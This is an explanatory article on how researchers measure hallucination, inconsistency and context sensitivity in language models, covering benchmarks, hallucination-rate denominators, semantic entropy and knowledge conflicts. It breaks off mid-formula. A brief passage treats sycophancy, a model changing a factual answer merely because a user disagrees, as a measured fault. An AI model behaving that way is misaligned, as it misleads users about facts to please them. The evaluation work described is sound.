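# Measuring hallucination, inconsistency and context sensitivity together in language models

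## What are hallucination, inconsistency and context sensitivity?

Hallucination, inconsistency and context sensitivity are three faults in the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the material in the model's prompt. A model is inconsistent when it gives different answers to the same question. It is context-sensitive when its answer changes because of material around the question, such as an added sentence, a document or an earlier turn of the conversation. Researchers usually measure these faults one at a time. A few frameworks measure two together, but no established one seems to report all three as separate measures of equal importance.

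The three faults are easier to tell apart with a description of how a model produces text. Given a prompt, the text that a user supplies, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, write the result as a conditional distribution, P(Y | x), which gives the probability of every possible output Y for a prompt x. Each run draws one answer from this distribution. Hallucination concerns the answer drawn, which has to be compared with the world or with a source. Inconsistency concerns whether the distribution changes when someone rewords the question, and context sensitivity concerns whether it changes when someone keeps the question's wording but adds other text to the prompt.

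In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the lead author's birthday and instructed it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each date is a hallucination, and the differences between them show inconsistency. The right response was to abstain, either by declining to answer or by answering "I don't know". The example does not show whether the model is context sensitive, because they did not vary the context around the question.

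### True to the world or true to the source

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for both false claims and unsupported ones. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to claims that the document did not support, even if those claims were true. With chatbots, which often answer without any document, it came to mean false statements about the world. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, conclude that the field still has no single operational definition.

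Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the supplied source. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) uses one passage to show that an answer can have either without the other. The passage, about the singer Taylor Swift, wrongly gives the title of her album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but not factual, while one that corrects the title to "1989" is factual but not faithful. A summary that omits the title is both. If it also says that her boyfriend Travis Kelce plays for the Cincinnati Bearcats, it is neither, because that claim is false and appears nowhere in the passage.

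Whether the silent correction is a fault depends on the task. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation declare a reference world, which determines what is true, and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. This seems right and takes little effort. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that, without such declarations, some authors treat the source itself as the facts, which makes "factuality" and "faithfulness" the same measurement.

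*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) raises a different objection, that the split confuses where an error comes from with how to grade it. If the context gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is correct, but the model has failed to use its input. The objection is fair for anyone who wants to repair the model. However, someone who has only the answers cannot observe where an error came from, but can at least check an answer against a stated standard.

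Unfaithful statements also come in two kinds. Some contradict the source, and others add claims that the source neither supports nor refutes. Older papers call the first kind "intrinsic" and the second "extrinsic". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an intrinsic example, in which a passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and a summary places it in central African mountain ranges. A claim that crocodiles live in the river would be extrinsic, because the passage neither supports nor refutes it. These terms are now ambiguous, because *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, uses "extrinsic" for output that does not agree with the model's training data.

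How an evaluator treats unverifiable claims can change a hallucination rate considerably. Liu and colleagues discuss a model that gives the fictional country of Freedonia two million inhabitants. They mark the claim "unknown" and count only claims marked "false" as hallucinations. Norman and colleagues count an unverified statement as a hallucination if the model offers it without a hedge. The definition at the start of this section counts a claim that goes beyond a supplied source as a hallucination, because a reader would assume it came from that source.

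Bang and colleagues would narrow the term differently, by excluding errors that agree with the training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 answers, a year later, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, although Paris had hosted the Games by then. They would call this a factual error but not a hallucination. They separate the two because the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing an answer by abstaining, but it needs new information to correct an outdated one. However, a person who believes the answer is equally misled either way. Outside evaluators can also rarely inspect training data, so they need the wider definition, which counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination.

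### Where inconsistency ends and context sensitivity begins

The vocabulary of consistency is no tidier. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed the research from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition, and some definitions that contradict each other. They do find two usual ways to test for it. An evaluator can run an identical prompt many times and compare the outputs, or can write several prompts that mean the same and compare the answers to those. Both test inconsistency. The usual summary is self-consistency, the chance that two answers to one question, drawn from different runs or wordings, agree. (The term has rivals. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) it stands for how often a model's use of a concept when it generates text matches its use of that concept when it evaluates text.)

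Tests of context sensitivity keep the question's wording fixed and change the text around it. Wu and colleagues take an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, 317 on one day and 295 on the day before, and put a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle in front of it. The added sentence is neutral context because it should not change the right answer, which is still 22. Relevant context should change the right answer, such as a preceding document that corrects the 295 to 300. A model that still answered 22 after reading that document would be ignoring the correction.

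Repeating a question or rewording it without changing its meaning tests for inconsistency, while adding or changing the material around it tests for context sensitivity. One reason to separate them this way is that the two tests go wrong in different ways. Researchers have to check that a reworded question still means the same thing and that an added sentence doesn't hint at the answer.

Many authors divide these terms differently. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) counts reordering the options of a multiple-choice question as a test of consistency, along with reordering the demonstrations, the worked examples that precede the question. Under the division used above, reordering the options does test consistency, because they are part of the question and the new order is an equivalent wording. But the demonstrations are part of the context, so reordering them tests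 context sensitivity. Huang and colleagues classify a lack of self-consistency within one answer as hallucination, as when a solution reaches 2x = 8 and continues with x = 3. The *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues*, a page on a personal website, instead treats hallucination as a form of inconsistency and puts prompt templates and changes of language under "cross-context sensitivity". None of these classifications is wrong, but two papers with "consistency" in the title may test quite different changes.

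### Two models and one question

A hypothetical example shows why one test prompt is not enough. An evaluator asks two models for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, once in each of five wordings that mean the same thing.

| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | Sydney |
| Which city is Australia's capital? | Sydney | Melbourne |
| Name the capital city of Australia. | Sydney | Canberra |
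| Australia's capital is which city? | Sydney | Melbourne |
| Tell me the capital of Australia. | Sydney | Sydney |

On a benchmark with only the top wording, both models give the same wrong answer, so there is no reason to prefer either. On one with only the third wording, Model B is right and Model A is wrong. Neither result describes the models well. Average accuracy over all five wordings is better (0% for A, 20% for B), but it doesn't show that A gives the same answer every time. Self-consistency, the share of answer pairs that agree, does show this. Five answers make ten pairs. All ten agree for A, which gives a score of 1. For B, only the pair of Sydney answers and the pair of Melbourne answers agree, which gives 2 out of 10, or 0.2.

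Ganesh and colleagues found a real pair of this kind in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Two versions of one model, Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, chose the same wrong option for a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B switched between answers, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

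*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) strictly defines errors like Model A's, using repeated runs of one prompt instead of rewordings. An error is "self-consistent" if 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same as the wrong answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Errors like Model B's, which change each time, are sometimes called confabulations.

With only one run for each wording, we can't tell whether Model B's answers changed because of the wording or because of random sampling. The table also doesn't vary the text around the question. If Model A switched its answer to Melbourne when the evaluator put a sentence about Australian wool exports before the question, it would be context-sensitive despite its perfect self-consistency.

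### From a failure rate to a risk

The share of wrong answers measures how often a model fails. Risk also depends on severity, which is how much harm would follow if someone acted on a wrong answer. A measurement becomes a dimension of risk when it covers a distinct way of failing and estimates both how often that failure happens and how much harm it does. The harm varies enormously. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research with invented cases, and warns that a hallucination in health care could threaten a patient's life. Norman and colleagues point to documented answers that gave voters the wrong date for early voting. A benchmark that marks each answer only right or wrong counts all of these errors equally. Qi and colleagues note that the yes-or-no labels in early summarisation datasets offered little insight into severity.

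Severity also depends on the pattern of the errors. If a user doubts Model A's answer and asks again, they get the same city, which looks like confirmation. Model B would probably name a different city, warning the user that its answers are unreliable. But because Model B's answers vary, someone with an agenda can keep asking until they get the one they want, a danger that Ganesh and colleagues call cherry-picking. Their distinction between persistent errors and randomness builds on this contrast.

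A model can have low failure rates without being useful. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, provided that this reply does not count as one. Such a model would also be perfectly consistent and unaffected by context. Any report on these faults therefore needs to include how often the model abstains.

### What a score belongs to, and how to check it

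A score may describe a single answer, a model or a benchmark. Wu and colleagues compute a consistency score for each question, then aggregate the scores into a profile of the model. Ganesh and colleagues measure self-consistency for each question, but they measure ambiguity for one model across a whole benchmark, as the share of questions whose answer changes under at least one of the prompt variations. If a benchmark held only the Australian question, ambiguity would be 0% for Model A and 100% for Model B. Because one change is enough, adding variations can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so a figure from five wordings is not comparable with one from fifty. Someone choosing between models can use an average, but someone about to act on one answer needs a score for that answer.

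AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores for single answers rank correct answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

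A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Calibration is a separate property from AUROC. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Models can also do badly on both. When Wu and colleagues asked 16 models to state their confidence on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the average AUROC was 0.490 and the average calibration error was 0.778.

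All of these measurements require deciding whether an answer is right and whether two answers are the same. This is easy with multiple-choice options. Free-text answers have to be read, and there are far too many for people to read, so researchers use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Wu and colleagues needed tens of millions of such comparisons and used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to make them. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a consistency score equal to the fraction of answer pairs that a judge model accepts as consistent. A judge that treats "Canberra" and "Canberra, in the Capital Territory" as different answers would report an inconsistency that does not exist. Ganesh and colleagues kept to multiple choice largely because judge models introduce their own errors, biases and inconsistencies, but they acknowledge that people mostly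 ask these systems open questions and expect free text back.

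## How are hallucination and inconsistency each measured?

An evaluator measures hallucination by checking the model's output against a reference, such as an answer key, an encyclopaedia or a supplied document. Measuring inconsistency only requires comparing the model's answers with each other. Qi and colleagues reviewed 105 automatic methods for evaluating hallucination, some of which use no reference and look for disagreement between answers instead. These methods give only an indirect sign of hallucination, because a model can repeat the same false answer, and when its answers differ, the comparison doesn't show which are false.

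### Short questions with known answers

The simplest test of hallucination uses questions that have one short answer. The evaluator puts each question to the model, usually without web access, and a judge model grades the response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Such questions are hard to write because the wording can allow a second answer. One example from HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" The answer could be President Truman, who removed him from command, or General Ridgway, who replaced him.

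HalluLens generates new questions for every evaluation, so that developers cannot train a model on the answers, even by accident. For the short-answer test, Bang and colleagues rank Wikipedia pages by how central they are in the site's network of links, which is a rough guide to how often a topic appears in training data. They draw 500 pages from each of ten difficulty levels. A language model writes a question from one section of each page and then, in a separate step, writes a reference answer from the same section. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of these answers and found that 2.8% were wrong. A model's scores typically varied by only about one percentage point over three runs with different questions.

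They assume that every model has trained on Wikipedia, so they count any abstention on this test as a "false refusal". The questions in a second test are about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, so abstaining is the only right response. Some of the names recombine parts of real names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and others are names that language models made up for businesses, events and products.

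Together the two tests show whether a model abstains mainly when no answer exists. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, abstained on 83% of the real questions and accepted 13% of the invented things as real, so it abstained about as often whether or not an answer existed. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on only 4% of the real questions but rejected 58% of the invented things. The comparison is rough because the two tests word their questions differently. GPT-4o's results also varied with the kind of invention. It accepted 66% of the recombined names but only 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products.

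### What the rate is a share of

Evaluators disagree on what denominator to use for the hallucination rate. Suppose that on the same 100 questions, Model C gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while Model D gets 55 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 30. D's hallucination rate is 15% of all questions, 21% of the answers it attempted (15 of 70), or 33% of the questions it did not answer correctly (15 of 45). C's rates are 40%, 40% and 100%. C has the higher accuracy, but D has the lower hallucination rate on all three denominators.

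Wrong answers as a share of all questions show how often a user will get a wrong answer. As a share of attempted answers, they show how far someone who already has an answer can trust it. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they show how often the model gives a wrong answer when it should have abstained, but this rate can rise even if the model makes no new errors. If D's developers taught it the answers to the 30 questions on which it abstains, it would have 85 right answers and the same 15 wrong ones, and the rate would rise from 33% to 100%.

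The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of real models. The table uses the short-answer results from HalluLens. Bang and colleagues published the accuracy and the share of attempted answers, and the other two columns are calculated from their refusal rates.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
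| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32% | 12% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 43% | 45% | 91% |

Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in its family, has the lowest hallucination rate of all 13 models as a share of attempted answers, the denominator that Bang and colleagues use. The small Llama model has a lower rate on either of the other denominators, but only because it abstains so often. GPT-4o has the highest accuracy and gives by far the most wrong answers per question. A single hallucination rate seems insufficient for choosing between these models, whichever denominator it uses. The raw counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would let readers compute whichever rate they need.

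### Rates for 2026 models

The models in HalluLens date from 2024. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual benchmark from a company that tests models independently, is a better source for current ones. The original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The October 2026 revision dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The company keeps some of the questions private, and 86 models' scores on those were almost identical to their scores on the public ones, which suggests that leaked answers have not distorted the ranking much.

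The denominator of the benchmark's hallucination rate is all questions not answered correctly, including partial answers and abstentions. In early November 2026, two Google models had the lowest rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which readers can use to work out the other rates.

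Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up about 24% of its right and wrong answers combined, and 69% of the questions it did not get right. Carbon's net score of 54 and 11% rate imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so wrong answers made up about 7% of its combined total. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

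Argon's hallucination rate was even lower, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, and so at most 46. With so few wrong answers, that means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Carbon led on net score but had a higher hallucination rate than Argon, so Tom's Hardware, in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), mistakenly reported that Carbon was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the original version of the benchmark was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). A rate that low means that the model hardly ever guessed, but it does not measure how much the model knew.

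Accuracy and hallucination rate have ranked models differently since the benchmark began. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked xAI's Grok 4 first on accuracy, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first on accuracy with 57%, but its net score of 20 was below those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). GPT-5.5 therefore answered about 37% of questions wrongly, or 86% of those it did not get right. Net scores have improved quickly, from a best of 4.8 in the paper that introduced the benchmark to 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's original version by September 2026.

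Laboratories also report hallucination in system cards, the technical reports they publish with their models. These are often more useful for comparing a model with its predecessor than with a competitor. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, although it would have appeared to improve if judged by accuracy alone.

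OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026. According to *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, the updated model had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its rates were still lower than those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart, without figures, so they cannot be compared with those of other laboratories.

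Most of these figures describe models that have to answer from memory. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos Preview, notes that all three factual benchmarks ran without web search or other tools. A chatbot that can search may do better than these figures suggest. The figures will also soon be out of date, and they do not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among that month's releases.

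### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or an explanation can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single true-or-false rating of the whole text is not very informative. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. Its successors, including SAFE (2024) and the long-answer test in HalluLens, follow the same basic procedure.

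A language model first divides each sentence into claims that can be true or false separately. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes the Japanese Empress's flag as having a chrysanthemum design on a white background. It contains one claim about the design and one about the background. Each claim must name the flag, because "it has a white background" can't be checked alone. A search then finds passages relevant to each claim. HalluLens searches only Wikipedia and retrieves the five closest passages. A judge model then decides whether the passages support the claim. Precision is the share of claims that are supported.

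Precision favors short answers. A model that makes only eight claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, while one that makes 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has 60%. Yet the longer answer contains three times as many supported claims. SAFE therefore also measures recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target, K. With the HalluLens target of 32, the short answer's recall is 8/32, or 25%, and the long answer's is 24/32, or 75%. The usual summary, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 40% for the short answer and 67% for the long one.

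Models with similar F1 scores can differ in precision and recall. On HalluLens, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet both had an F1 of about 58.5%, but Haiku had a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%, while Sonnet had 57% and 65%. Sonnet produced more supported claims, but a larger share of its claims were unsupported. Sonnet may be the better choice for a reader who will check every claim, and Haiku is probably better for one who will check none.

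Claim-by-claim scores also depend on the reference. A true claim that is missing from Wikipedia counts against a model in HalluLens but might pass under a method that searches the whole web. The automatic verdicts on the long-answer test matched human ones in 76.8% of cases, which makes them less reliable than the judge model's verdicts on short answers, which were about 96% accurate.

### Answers checked against a document

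When the model works from a document, the evaluator tests faithfulness instead of factuality. The model summarises the document or answers a question about it, and a person or a judge model checks whether the document entails each statement in the output. A document entails a statement if anyone who accepts the document must also accept the statement. A true statement therefore fails if the document does not support it.

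An evaluator can report either the share of statements that the source document does not support or the share of summaries that contain at least one such statement. If 2% of statements are unsupported and they are distributed at random, about 18% of ten-statement summaries will contain one. The second measure therefore rises with summary length even when the first stays the same.

HalluLens adopts existing benchmarks for this kind of test, including FaithEval and a leaderboard for summaries run by the company Vectara. FaithEval uses documents that contradict themselves or contain factual errors, so a faithful answer may be false. Qi and colleagues describe two other datasets relevant to how well the checking works. RAGTruth separates evident hallucinations from subtle ones in answers based on retrieved documents, and FaithBench collects summaries that the best automatic detectors misjudge.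 A low hallucination rate from an automatic checker may therefore mean only that the remaining errors are too subtle for it to detect.

Artificial Analysis runs a newer benchmark in which models read legal case files and write documents such as memos. It is a version of a benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. A panel of three judge models grades 120 private tasks. The grading accounts for severity, though crudely, by giving no credit to a memo that contains a material hallucination, meaning one that matters to the work, even if the memo meets every other criterion.

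### Agreement between repeated answers

The basic measure of inconsistency is self-consistency, the share of answer pairs that agree. Suppose an evaluator asks one question ten times, in separate conversations, and gets groups of 6, 3 and 1 matching answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 15 agree within the group of 6 and 3 within the group of 3, so self-consistency is 18/45, or 0.4.

A self-consistency score depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so its answers to a repeated prompt should be identical, although some providers do not guarantee this. Its answers vary more at higher temperatures, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

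Counting exact matches works for names and dates, but long recommendations hardly ever match exactly, so researchers need to measure how similar they are in meaning. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 responses to the same prompt and used BERTScore to compare all 190 pairs.

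BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then combines the similarities into a score of about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Shrivastava and colleagues subtracted this score from 1 and averaged the results over the pairs, so a higher number means more inconsistency.

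To interpret the inconsistency scores, they altered ordinary answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, and rearranging the text produced 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the form as similar as possible produced 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning, and all five models exceeded that threshold. One pair of GPT-4 responses scored 0.73. Both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations, but one proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel, while the other proposed spending $200 million on automated defences and letting naval crews use non-lethal force.

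The 0.25 threshold is questionable because two recommendations that a model writes independently will differ in wording, order and detail, and these small differences could add up to 0.25 even if the recommendations agree on what to do. However, Shrivastava and colleagues also read the responses and found that the recommended actions often had little in common. The score also depends on how open the question is. When they added a specific incident for the models to respond to, inconsistency fell, probably because there were fewer reasonable responses. Scores from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable.

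They also compared the effects of temperature and wording in four OpenAI models. Even at a temperature of 0.2, identical prompts produced responses that differed in meaning. When they set the temperature to 0 and used 20 differently worded prompts with the same meaning, inconsistency was about as high as at 0.2 for three of the models and lower for GPT-4. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore doesn't make a model consistent for users who phrase their questions differently. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies.

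### Semantic entropy and confabulation

A different method sorts answers into groups by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They put two answers in the same group if another language model, GPT-3.5, judged that each entailed the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital.

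They then compute the entropy of the groups. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where the sum runs over all the groups. The full version calculates P(c) from the probabilities that the model gave to each answer's words. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of the sampled answers in each group. It performs about as well, and it also works when a provider does not disclose the probabilities.

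For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, the discrete version gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten answers with the same meaning form one group with a probability of 1, so their entropy is −ln 1, or zero, whether they are all right or all wrong. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times when asked for Australia's capital gets the same score as one that answers "Canberra" ten times.

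Semantic entropy and self-consistency both depend only on the sizes of the groups, but they can rank the same sets of answers differently. Ten answers split into two groups of five have a self-consistency of 0.44 and an entropy of 0.69. If seven answers form one group and the other three each differ, self-consistency rises to 0.47, but entropy also rises, to 0.94, which indicates less consistency. The rankings differ because entropy gives more weight to the number of different meanings.

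Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details, such as the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, although the prompt is identical. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong and from systematic failures of reasoning, and do not claim to detect either.

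High entropy alone does not prove that a model is confabulating. If someone asks a model to name a prime number, ten different answers can all be right. The method works best on questions with one correct answer, and the researchers mostly tested it on such questions.

They used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic, and six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. For each question, they graded one answer generated at a low temperature and checked whether semantic entropy could predict if it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, reached 0.691. Asking the model how likely its own answer was to be true reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state reached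 0.687.

These were strong results in 2024, but the conditions suited the method. The researchers left out the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They also found that asking the model about its own answer worked better in larger models, and suggested that this approach might eventually match semantic entropy. The models they tested are now several generations old, so 0.790 is not a good estimate of how well semantic entropy works today.

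Long answers need an extra step because two paragraphs hardly ever entail each other. In the military simulation, Shrivastava and colleagues found no pair of responses that fully agreed in meaning, so strict grouping would have put each of the 20 responses in its own group and given every model the same entropy. Farquhar and colleagues adapted claim-by-claim checking. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, put those questions to GPT-4 again, and measured the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. This entropy predicted which claims were false better than asking GPT-4 directly, without using a reference.

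Later work has focused on how answers are grouped. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998, but some of its repeated answers gave only the year. The algorithm put these in a separate group and wrongly flagged a confabulation. The order of the answers can also change the result, because the algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each group. Suppose the entailment judge classifies "October 1998" as equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "1998", but not those two as equivalent to each other. If "October 1998" comes first, all three answers form one group and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" ends up alone and the entropy is 0.64.

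Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, avoid this by letting an answer belong partly to several groups. They score each pair of answers by combining how similar their overall meaning is with whether each entails the other. The entailment check is necessary because contradictory statements about the same topic can look very similar. They also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting for how much rare meanings count. Li and Du report more stable results than earlier methods, especially with few samples, although they tested only short answers. Like the original method, theirs misses errors that the model repeats consistently, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

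## When is it a fault for an answer to change with its context?

On a question with one right answer, a model should not give a false answer, and it should not give different answers from one run to the next. Context sensitivity is not always a fault, because a model that never changed its answer could not use new information from a document. A model should ignore neutral context and follow relevant context. It fails if it changes its answer when the added text gives it no reason to, or keeps its answer when the added text should have changed it.

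An evaluator needs to report separately how often a model changes its answers when the added text is neutral and when it is relevant, because very different models can have the same overall rate of change. Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions, then asks them again with neutral text added to 100 and text that should change the answer added to the other 100. An ideal model changes none of its answers in the neutral group and all of them in the relevant group, so it changes 50% overall. Model E changes half of its answers in each group, which is also 50%. Model F changes all of its answers in the neutral group and none in the relevant group, which is again 50%.

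The evaluator also has to decide which context is neutral. *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues* has a separate category for sycophancy, which includes changing an answer because the user disagrees. If the user only says "I don't think that's right", the message is neutral context for a factual question because it contains no evidence. If the user adds a good reason, the message becomes relevant context. A test that counts every change after a disagreement as sycophancy would therefore penalise a model for accepting a valid correction.

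### Context that supplies missing information

Some questions are hard to answer without context. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 180 medical images, divided equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each model received each image twice, in separate sessions. One prompt asked only for the most likely diagnosis, while the other also gave the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 24.0% with the added details.

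Hallucinations also became less common with clinical information. Two radiologists looked for findings that were absent from the image and for mistakes about the type of image or the part of the body. The published hallucination rate fell from 83.5% of assessments to 67.4%, but the count printed beside the first figure is 1,026 out of 1,260, which is 81.4%. The published rates for invented findings alone are also 81.4% without clinical information and 67.4% with it, so the like-for-like fall is probably 14 percentage points rather than 16.

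A test that treated every changed answer as a fault would penalize the models for these improvements. But the clinical information also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Each model answered only once under each condition, so chance may explain some of the changes in both directions. The longer prompt also included a question about which finding had led to the diagnosis. It named the type of image too, which may partly explain why misidentifications fell from 6.8% to 2.5%.

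It's unclear how much the models used the images. Von der Stück and colleagues found that the models often justified their diagnoses with the symptoms. A model told that an elderly patient has hip pain after a fall could guess a fracture without examining the X-ray. Giving the models the text without the image would show how often they can do this. Readers would also find it hard to notice the invented findings, since the radiologists judged 70% of the models' descriptions plausible for the stated diagnosis, whether or not the image showed what they described. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but it's still necessary to test what a model does with each part of its input.

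### A document against the model's own knowledge

Relevant context is harder to score when it contradicts what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of knowledge conflict. A document can contradict the model's knowledge, two documents can contradict each other, or the model's knowledge can contradict itself, so that the model answers differently when a question is reworded. Only the first two kinds concern context sensitivity.

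*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper about models that write code, uses the simplest measure of reliance on a document. The evaluator asks a question alone and records the answer, then asks it again with a document that contradicts that answer. The evaluator classifies the new answer as matching the original answer, the document or neither. Other researchers have reported a "memorization ratio", the share of such conflicts in which the model keeps its original answer.

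Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, object that a single ratio for a model does not show which documents persuade it or on which subjects it is easily persuaded. They define a persuasion score for each context c placed before a question q:

ψ(c) = Σ P(a | c, q) ln [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)].

The sum runs over all possible answers a. P(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer after that context, and P(a | q) is its probability averaged over all the contexts. A score of zero means that the context makes no difference. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of its contexts:

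χ = Σ P(c) ψ(c).

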